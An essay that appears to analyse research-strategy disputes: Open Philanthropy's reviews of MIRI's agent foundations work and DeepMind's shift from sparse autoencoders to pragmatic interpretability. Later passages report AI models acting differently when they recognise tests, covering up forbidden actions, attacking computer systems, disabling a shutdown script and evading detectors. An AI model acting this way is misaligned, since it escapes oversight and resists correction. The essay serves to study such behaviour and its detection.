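*Agent foundations* is mathematical research into how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker should work, and it became MIRI's main focus in 2013. One of its central problems is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about claims that one could work out in principle but hasn't. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires someone who is certain of some facts to be certain of everything that follows from them. For example, every digit of π follows from the definition of π, so an ideal reasoner would know them all, but a person who hasn't done the calculation or an AI with limited computing time would not. MIRI wanted rules for how confident to be in such claims.

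*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) describes two early attempts. In the first, probabilities obey logical relations, so if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1 even before anyone knows which is true. In the second, the reasoner learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it considers a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest ways of achieving both conflicted. Later in 2016, MIRI's researchers found a method that achieves both, called *logical induction*. It treats probabilities roughly as prices in a betting market, and the prices are good if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

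MIRI also studied systems that reason about themselves. An AI that rewrites its own code has to judge whether the new version will reason reliably. But theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. MIRI looked for weaker forms of self-trust that avoid this obstacle. A third topic was decision theory, including how an AI should act when it faces an exact copy of itself that will make the same choice.

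Soares expected advanced AI systems to use rules of thumb rather than be built out of theorem provers. But he thought a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable ideal probably wouldn't work well either.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, later summarised MIRI's case. In his summary, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They should therefore start by working out such an account. Soares called this a decent summary but amended the part about minor mistakes. He was worried about small early choices that make a system very hard to align later, and compared them to a decision from the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks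 the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He didn't think the code had to be free of bugs, and he expected most serious flaws to just stop a system from working.

MIRI argued in 2016 that alignment could be many times harder than building AI, which would be a strong reason to start early.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy evaluated the progress of MIRI's research separately from its relevance. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. The technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, mainly to help judge progress. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth item, the logical induction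 result, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and at the end the staff and advisers met for a day.

The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper on self-reference in a theorem prover, which its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written.

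The advisers generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. Some thought it would help but that the problems were hard to make progress on. The advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its overall verdict on relevance "particularly tentative".

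Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, rather than a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for making any grant, including MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and thought MIRI was well placed to study how standard ones could go wrong. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.

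Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. But his optimism could also explain why he had thought about it longer, since people are likely to spend more time on questions they find promising.

### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. The table shows the probabilities Soares gave for the external reviewers' verdicts, alongside their actual verdicts on each paper. For one paper, the actual verdict shown is that of all the reviewers together.

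| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexcited, though one liked the general area |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, the other little that was new |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

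Soares correctly predicted the general response. He also foresaw that reviewers would ask why *Asymptotic Convergence* had not used standard simplifications, which he thought would have changed the problem MIRI cared about. But he had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good verdict. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer then said that gaps in the proofs, though probably fixable, left the result's validity unestablished. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague posted clarifications.

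Open Philanthropy reports that MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because there wasn't time for enough discussion. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence about progress. Suppose that reviewers call 8% of papers good when the papers contain real progress and 4% when they don't. An unfavourable review would then lower a credence of 0.30 in real progress only to 0.29, while a favourable one would raise it to 0.46.

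The forecast's accuracy is no evidence that MIRI had made progress, since a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same forecast. The foundation couldn't fund everyone who said that experts wouldn't appreciate their work. It would have learned more from two sets of probabilities for the reviews, one assuming that the work was good and the other assuming that it wasn't. It could then have calculated how much each review should count.

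In an email before the reviews, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect an unenthusiastic response. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult-looking proofs as a sign that researchers were still groping for a solution. Good ideas often look obvious afterwards, but trivial ones do too, so reviewers still need a way to tell them apart.

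Soares objected more specifically to the choice of papers. He thought neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting alone. Together they showed that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflict, and he had wanted reviewers to count them as one result. He thought another MIRI paper had a better than 40% chance of a good verdict, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. The reviewers therefore judged a sample that was not MIRI's best by ordinary academic standards.

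### Dewey's argument

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller account of his doubts. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would do much to prevent those mistakes.

He had only about 25% credence that the work would apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone to fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, the best-known such description, describes an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him that it had inspired them, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the systems of 2017. He said that evidence from attempts to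 apply such descriptions to existing systems was most likely to raise his credence.

Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. If it were good basic science, he would have expected a reasonable number of outsiders to recognise it. He thought MIRI's position outside universities and its unfamiliar writing style explained only part of the lack of interest. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, which didn't suggest that style alone had put them off. Researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had promoted, such as how to build systems that accept correction, and Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his research.

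Dewey then gave the best counterexample he knew to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously thought so. Yet it had won far fewer advocates among philosophers than he would have expected. He still believed the work was good and attributed its reception to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for the rest of agent foundations because he had no comparable endorsement from experts who had studied it closely.

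This is a sensible way to use a lack of advocates as evidence, because it also takes account of who has studied the agenda. Four admirers are a good sign if only five people have studied an agenda, but a bad sign if 500 have. But Dewey's argument depends heavily on the judgement of four Open Philanthropy advisers, whose assessment he called probably the most important evidence on this point.

For these two reasons, he thought there was about a 20% chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help people build aligned AI if relatively little other alignment research took place. His third reason was that other research would take place. He was about 75% confident that a different approach, training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, was more promising. If that approach worked, MIRI's research would add little. This, rather than any new doubt about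 MIRI's mathematics, lowered his estimate to about 10%. The lower figure is more useful to a funder because it accounts for other people's research.

Dewey also took MIRI's opinion into account in his estimate. He considered its staff thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about AI risk, and their optimism raised his minimum credence. He thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. Conciliationism requires something like this of sceptics, who must also move towards the views of the people they doubt.

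At 10%, he still wanted to fund some of the work. Other funders were unlikely to support it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if the research proved valuable. He wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether it mattered more than it seemed, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. He was less keen to pay for expansion, because research that attracted few AI researchers would do less to build the field.

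### Where Soares thought the disagreement lay

Soares conceded many of the reviewers' technical points, including that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that *Asymptotic Convergence* added little to existing knowledge. He traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two broader questions. He thought aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first than they did. These were good cruxes, but reviewing the five papers could not have settled either question.

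In his 2017 replies to Dewey, Soares pointed to basic theory that had proved useful, including the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. Dewey then asked which failures of an AI system the research would prevent. Soares answered that individual research problems seldom correspond to individual failures. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, including systems that deceive their programmers. Basic science often works like this, but it leaves sceptics without intermediate results to check.

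The two sides also had trouble understanding each other. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had learned, and Soares saw from this that many of his ideas had not come across as he intended. Soares blamed himself for not asking Dewey earlier to explain the ideas back. Lewis's test of showing one's evidence to the experts works only if the experts understand it.

Gregory Lewis thought that, after 100 hours of Dewey's time and a panel of experts, the best explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or wasn't doing much good research. He bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not view the research more favourably.

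### One enthusiastic reviewer

Lewis lost the bet. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received by then.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

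With the invented rates used earlier for severe reviewers, one favourable review outweighs one rejection but not two. Open Philanthropy's response fits this fairly well, since the organisation took the praise seriously without adopting the reviewer's view.

A funder that keeps asking experts about a useless agenda will eventually find one who admires it. If each expert has a 5% chance of doing so, there is about an even chance that at least one of 13 will. But most of the twelve earlier reviewers had not assessed logical induction, a new and stronger result, so the foundation was not simply repeating its question. Lewis and Shulman had bet on a funder's next opinion, not on whether the research would make AI safer, which nobody could yet settle.

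### MIRI's changes of direction

In 2017 MIRI also started a new programme, most of it unpublished. Its researchers hoped to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning behind modern neural networks. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main focus. They also thought the work was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the programme badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was flawed.

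Some readers took this to mean that MIRI was giving up agent foundations. A MIRI staff member corrected them, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 programme but not the older research. In the same update, MIRI picked out two pieces of theoretical research as its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's new framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right.

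MIRI made a larger change in 2023, putting policy and public communication ahead of research, and announced it the following year. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. MIRI's leaders wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. At least one person at MIRI dissented, arguing that research was still its greater strength in the medium to long term.

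MIRI then parted ways with its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had considered sponsoring the team as an independent group but decided against it. A staff member who still thought it good that the work existed later explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Several former team members sought money through a new umbrella organisation, which received relatively little.

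MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of its own alignment research, but most of its plans for 2026 were about communication and policy. It has kept to those plans. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service about AI and repeated the call for a global halt. In September the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* explained how governments could verify what companies use their computing power for. MIRI's latest updates are also about policy and public warnings rather than the mathematics of ideal reasoning.

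### Who was right

The programme that MIRI's 2020 statement described as a failure began the year after the review. The reviewers never assessed it, so the statement was not an admission that they had been right. The failure is some evidence about the judgement of MIRI's leaders, because they had been more excited about this programme than about anything else, but it is only weak evidence about agent foundations.

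MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team in 2024 is better evidence for the reviewers' view, because it concerned the research they had doubted. Lack of time was one of MIRI's main reasons for turning away from technical research, and the reviewers had been most confident that agent foundations would not help if transformative AI came soon. But MIRI's leaders did not accept Dewey's view that other safety research was more promising, because they were pessimistic about nearly all of it.

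The reviewers' condition covers the 20 years to 2036. Deep learning now dominates AI, and its systems are far more capable than those of 2016, so the condition looks much more likely to be met than it did then. No one has shown that agent foundations research made those systems safer, so the advisers' conditional prediction seems correct so far. Soares's hope that basic research might lead the field to a different kind of AI now seems unlikely to be fulfilled.

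MIRI also held that building very capable AI without understanding its reasoning would probably end in catastrophe. If so, the success of deep learning makes the situation worse, because developers train neural networks without that understanding. Even if the reviewers were right that agent foundations would not be ready in time, MIRI could still be right that people needed something like it. Dewey's preferred approach has fared better in practice, since developers now train language models partly on human examples and feedback. Researchers still disagree about whether such training will keep far more capable systems safe.

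It is also unclear how many of the review's opinions were independent. Dewey's preference for training AI on human reasoning drew heavily on the writing of Christiano, who was one of the advisers. All four advisers had also co-written a 2016 paper proposing research problems in the safety of machine learning systems. They were therefore well placed to know the alternatives to MIRI's agenda, but they also had a stake in them. If they all assumed that advanced AI would grow out of existing methods, their four verdicts on relevance should count for less than four independent ones. That assumption now looks correct, however, so sharing it would not by itself have made their verdicts wrong. Rivalry doesn't explain the verdicts well either, because Christiano was the adviser most favourable to MIRI, even though his own approach was the main alternative in Dewey's argument.

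The eight outside reviewers had less of a stake in the choice between safety agendas, but Open Philanthropy had asked them mainly about progress. Their lukewarm view of the early papers was reasonable, and Soares shared much of it. An outstanding outsider later admired logical induction, a result from the same line of research, but this doesn't show that the early verdicts were mistaken or that the result will help with AI safety.

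Opinions within MIRI are still favourable. One employee, speaking personally in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought the later research push was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. A reasonable bet can fail, but MIRI originally promised a different benefit from influence on how people discuss agency.

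Open Philanthropy's decision is easier to defend than either side's forecasts. It believed the work would probably not help, paid for some of it anyway, and increased its support after an unusually favorable review. Even if agent foundations never makes an AI system safer, a 10% chance that it would help significantly could have justified a modest grant. MIRI did later change direction, but its reviewers did not persuade it to. In 2020 and 2024 its leaders cited slow progress, the time they thought remained, and a more receptive public.

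## Why interpretability researchers split over changing course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer than MIRI to doing what its critics wanted. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had commented on Gao's draft, and both men knew about much the same experiments, so ignorance of the evidence doesn't explain why they chose differently.

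### Taking a network apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. The ambitious goal is to recover those rules, much as a programmer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version. If researchers succeeded, they could check whether a model was deceiving people without inferring it from the model's behaviour.

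In 2022 researchers traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a certain kind of sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. They left out another large class of components and didn't explain why those two names were the candidates.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to separate these patterns. It learns a dictionary of patterns and represents each internal state of the first network as a mixture of a few entries, such as 0.8 of "France" plus 0.5 of "restaurant". Researchers, or another AI, label each entry by looking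 at which texts activate it.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective. If h is the internal state, z lists the amount of each entry, and ĥ is the state rebuilt from those entries, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt state differs from the original. The second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers can therefore compare two autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild states with the same number of entries. But neither term measures whether the entries are concepts the model uses.

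### What the sceptics said

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that for almost any safety task, people would probably do better without interpretability. If a company found deception in a language model, he expected it to have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. He especially doubted the plan to list all of a model's concepts and check for dangerous ones. A concept that seems to represent a gun may show only that the model recognises guns, and a model could deceive people without any single part of it being dangerous. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

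Richard Ngo replied to Segerie's post that nobody can foresee what a scientific breakthrough will make possible, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost anything. He was right that it can't show which research to choose, but it is a good reason not to demand a detailed plan from every project. In a later review of his post, Segerie was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

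Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubted that the goal was achievable at all. They think large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and if someone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

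This argument is strong against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding.

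Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had disappointed. One mapped which parts of an image mattered to a network, but the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. DeepMind researchers had spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. The list also included DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders from two months earlier, so that item added no new evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach that Hendrycks had helped to develop.

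### The prediction that failed

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It designed versions that rebuilt internal states more accurately with the same number of entries, and showed that the technique still worked on very large models. But nobody could say how accurate was accurate enough, or what a better score would allow people to do, so the team was like the researcher who answers doubts about relevance with a chart of rising detection rates. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

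The team learned more once it used *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models chosen because success would show progress towards the real goal. One was to recognise when a user wanted something harmful, even if they disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. Such a probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few dictionary entries would pick out the relevant concept and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

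Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also had harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also got worse when the team gave them the states rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the originals, so the autoencoders seem to have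 lost some of the information the task required.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because they had already helped both kinds of probe. They had helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and the team had corrected this before testing. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders a powerful way to discover things that nobody was looking for. For example, one dictionary entry is active when a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Changing the strength of such entries could make a model invent an answer or say that it didn't know. But the team found simpler methods better when people already know what they want to detect or change.

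Segerie was therefore only half right. The sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler method, but that method also uses the model's internal states.

### What the tests did and what the critics did

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. They were also influenced by other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal state). And they were struck by how few tasks anyone had found where autoencoders clearly beat simple methods.

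Consider a researcher who starts with a credence of 0.30 that sparse autoencoders will transform interpretability. If a failed test were as strong a piece of evidence as a rejection from the severe reviewers in the earlier example, one failure would lower that credence to 0.18, and four independent failures would lower it to about 0.03. Smith and colleagues therefore had good reason to wait for more than one failure before changing course.

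The four failures were not fully independent, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at spotting flawed data. Smith and colleagues counted this paper as outside evidence, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan were among its five authors. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same project, warned that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a model's states may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

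Critics had made many of these points before the tests. Nanda and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March report, for being right about many of them "well before we were". They also credit Potts, Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and several others. Despite these arguments, the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues think they would have struggled to reach their conclusion confidently without proxy tasks.

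The critics seem to have mattered mainly by persuading the team to ask what the technique could do that simpler ones couldn't. The team then learned the answer for several tasks from experiments. Testing a question that critics raise is a better use of disagreement than just moving one's confidence closer to theirs, at least when the test takes months rather than decades.

In reply to the announcement, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a habit of treating Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, as a genius. If many researchers had adopted the ambitious programme because they admired Olah, their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. But DeepMind's team did not accept Hendrycks's view of the whole field. It stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders because it thought they were getting too much of the field's effort, and it wanted the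 field to keep pursuing complete reverse-engineering alongside other approaches.

The change also reflected a success. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal states on a prompt about being tested and on one about ordinary use, and subtracted it while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The subtraction might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt it. Earlier that year Potts, an enthusiast for the field, had written that he still couldn't point to a success story in safety. The Anthropic success came from an extremely simple method, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

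### Gao's case for continuing

Gao compares most pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but the programmer can draw the wrong conclusions from them. A debugger shows the program's whole state and may reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks fully understanding a model would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming.

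He also expects very capable AI to differ greatly from today's models. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, but researchers who understand why a method works have some idea of when it will fail.

His main evidence of progress comes from networks trained with most of the possible connections missing. His team can explain behaviours in these networks that are about as complicated as the one involving "Mary" and "John" with half a dozen small components, while the explanation from 2022 used more than 1,500 components of that size. To check an explanation, the team replaces everything outside it with average values and sees whether the network can still do the task.

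These networks are new and small, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not exact, and Gao doesn't expect the method to work on the largest models. He hopes to produce a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1 and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. Randomly chosen parts of these networks are much harder to understand than the parts his team has explained. If researchers report only the behaviours they explained, they will overestimate how much of a network they understand.

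Gao admits that complete understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies trying. One critic answered that no person could grasp all the detail in a large model, and that proving one explanation correct would still require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao wanted only explanations that were good enough, the critic saw little reason to call the programme ambitious. But the critic liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

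### Training an AI to interpret another AI

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes giving the detailed work to an AI assistant. In its main example, one part of the assistant reads a model's internal state and compresses it into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only that list and must predict what the model will do or answer questions about the model. Researchers can measure how accurate the predictions are, as the pragmatists want. To predict well across many cases, the assistant would also have to learn a great deal about the model, which is what Gao wants somebody to do.

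Under this proposal, the assistant would understand the whole network so that no single person had to, but people would still have to decide whether to trust its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an automated system can repeat one error across everything it analyses and produce explanations that look more rigorous than they are. They recommend that human experts check a random sample without knowing which explanations other methods have already confirmed. Such checks are practical for labels on dictionary entries, but harder for a claim that a model contains no hidden plan.

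### The cruxes

Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they think very capable AI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that they favour research that would help by then. Someone who expects it much later has more reason to agree with Gao. But expected timing alone doesn't determine which approach a researcher prefers. Nanda and colleagues would want frequent tests even if they had 20 years, and some supporters of the ambitious programme think very capable AI may arrive soon but hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining research.

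Researchers disagree more deeply about whether partial understanding is enough. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their method still helped. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, so they think methods that work now have a fair chance of working on those systems. Gao doesn't expect this resemblance. Other supporters of his position add that a model trained to avoid triggering a detector may learn to hide what the detector looks for. A partial method might then fail on the models that most need checking. Experiments on today's models can't fully settle this disagreement, though researchers can test how quickly models learn to evade particular detectors.

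Both sides think progress needs measuring but disagree about how. Gao measures how faithfully an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on his strictest measures, so he uses weaker measures and raises the standard over time. Nanda and colleagues would judge the ambitious programme by what its methods can do on proxy tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

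People were still objecting in 2026 that proxy tasks may favour quick results over understanding. An interpretability researcher has to build tools and study internal states, then compete on the same score with somebody who only rewrites the prompt. If only winning projects continue, a project that loses to the prompt will end even if it taught people how a model works. Ngo made a related complaint to DeepMind's team, doubting that Newton or Darwin would have got far if they had considered only plans they expected to produce results within ten years.

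Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by allowing tasks that test understanding directly. In one, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. They also allow projects that begin with curiosity, although their team aims to look for signs of success after two weeks. They accept that this may sacrifice some breakthroughs, but argue that most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so one more person would do more good by being practical. This argument depends on how the field currently divides its effort, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether too many people work on complete reverse-engineering.

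The hidden-goal task resembles the work of the researcher who trains small models to hide a goal and then tries to uncover it. DeepMind's team would count success at it as evidence for her methods, but not as proof that they are relevant. In the original version, the investigators had data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could do much of the investigation. Someone planning to deceive a company would not leave such documents for it to find. The researcher could make her own task a better proxy for real deception by withholding the data.

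### What the results of late 2026 favour

Evidence from the past few months mostly supports DeepMind's judgement of sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of them and found that how useful they appear depends heavily on what they are compared with. Some studies found that classifiers built on autoencoders did better than ordinary ones, but another found that much of this advantage disappeared against a stronger ordinary classifier. In a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and a similar method using an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not have caused the whole difference.

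The same review supports part of Gao's case, because it describes how a successful intervention can mislead. In one study, researchers changed a model's answer by altering a pattern in its internal state, but the change worked through a route the model didn't normally use, so it didn't show how the model had produced its original answer. Scoring the method only by whether the answer changed would have missed this. Gao's kind of measure has problems too. When researchers applied autoencoders to a network with random weights, the entries got about the same marks on some common scores of understandability as those from a trained network.

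The ambitious programme has not yet produced what Gao hoped for. Barez and colleagues report that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that nobody knows whether they will carry over to the largest models. They judge it more robust to deception than the pragmatic approach but much harder to scale, and they don't recommend either for every purpose. The ambitious programme still attracts interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argues that networks may be easier to understand than most people think, though this interest isn't evidence that Cammarata is right.

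On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme, announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Over the past year, the team had moved from trying to fully understand networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues had already named Jack Lindsey among the people who influenced them, so this change does not independently confirm DeepMind's decision.

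Lindsey's reasons also differ. He emphasises a growing need for interpretability rather than disappointment with it. Anthropic has had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking". Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what the models do write.

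That weakens one of the simple methods that the pragmatists recommended. In 2025 DeepMind's team investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion about which instruction took priority. When they clarified the prompt, the model always complied. If future models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will more often have to study their internals. That is a fair reason for Gao's side to want deeper understanding, but it doesn't show that his programme will provide it in time.

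## When to stop, given the costs of being wrong

If DeepMind's team was wrong to give sparse autoencoders less priority, it lost some time, and other groups can still develop them. A researcher who persists with a useless agenda may lose several years of her career, but this mostly hurts her and her funder. A mistake can be far more serious if the research does harm, or if too little time remains to correct it.

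### Useless research and harmful research

In the earlier example, the researcher's credence that her agenda would help fell to 0.18 after one rejection. If success is worth 100, the agenda has an expected value of 18, before subtracting the value of her time. Critics who think the work is useless can push that figure towards zero, but critics who think it is harmful can push it below zero. If there is also a 0.05 chance that the agenda does as much harm as a success would do good, its value falls to 13. If the chance of harm is 0.20, the value is −2, and doing nothing would be better than continuing.

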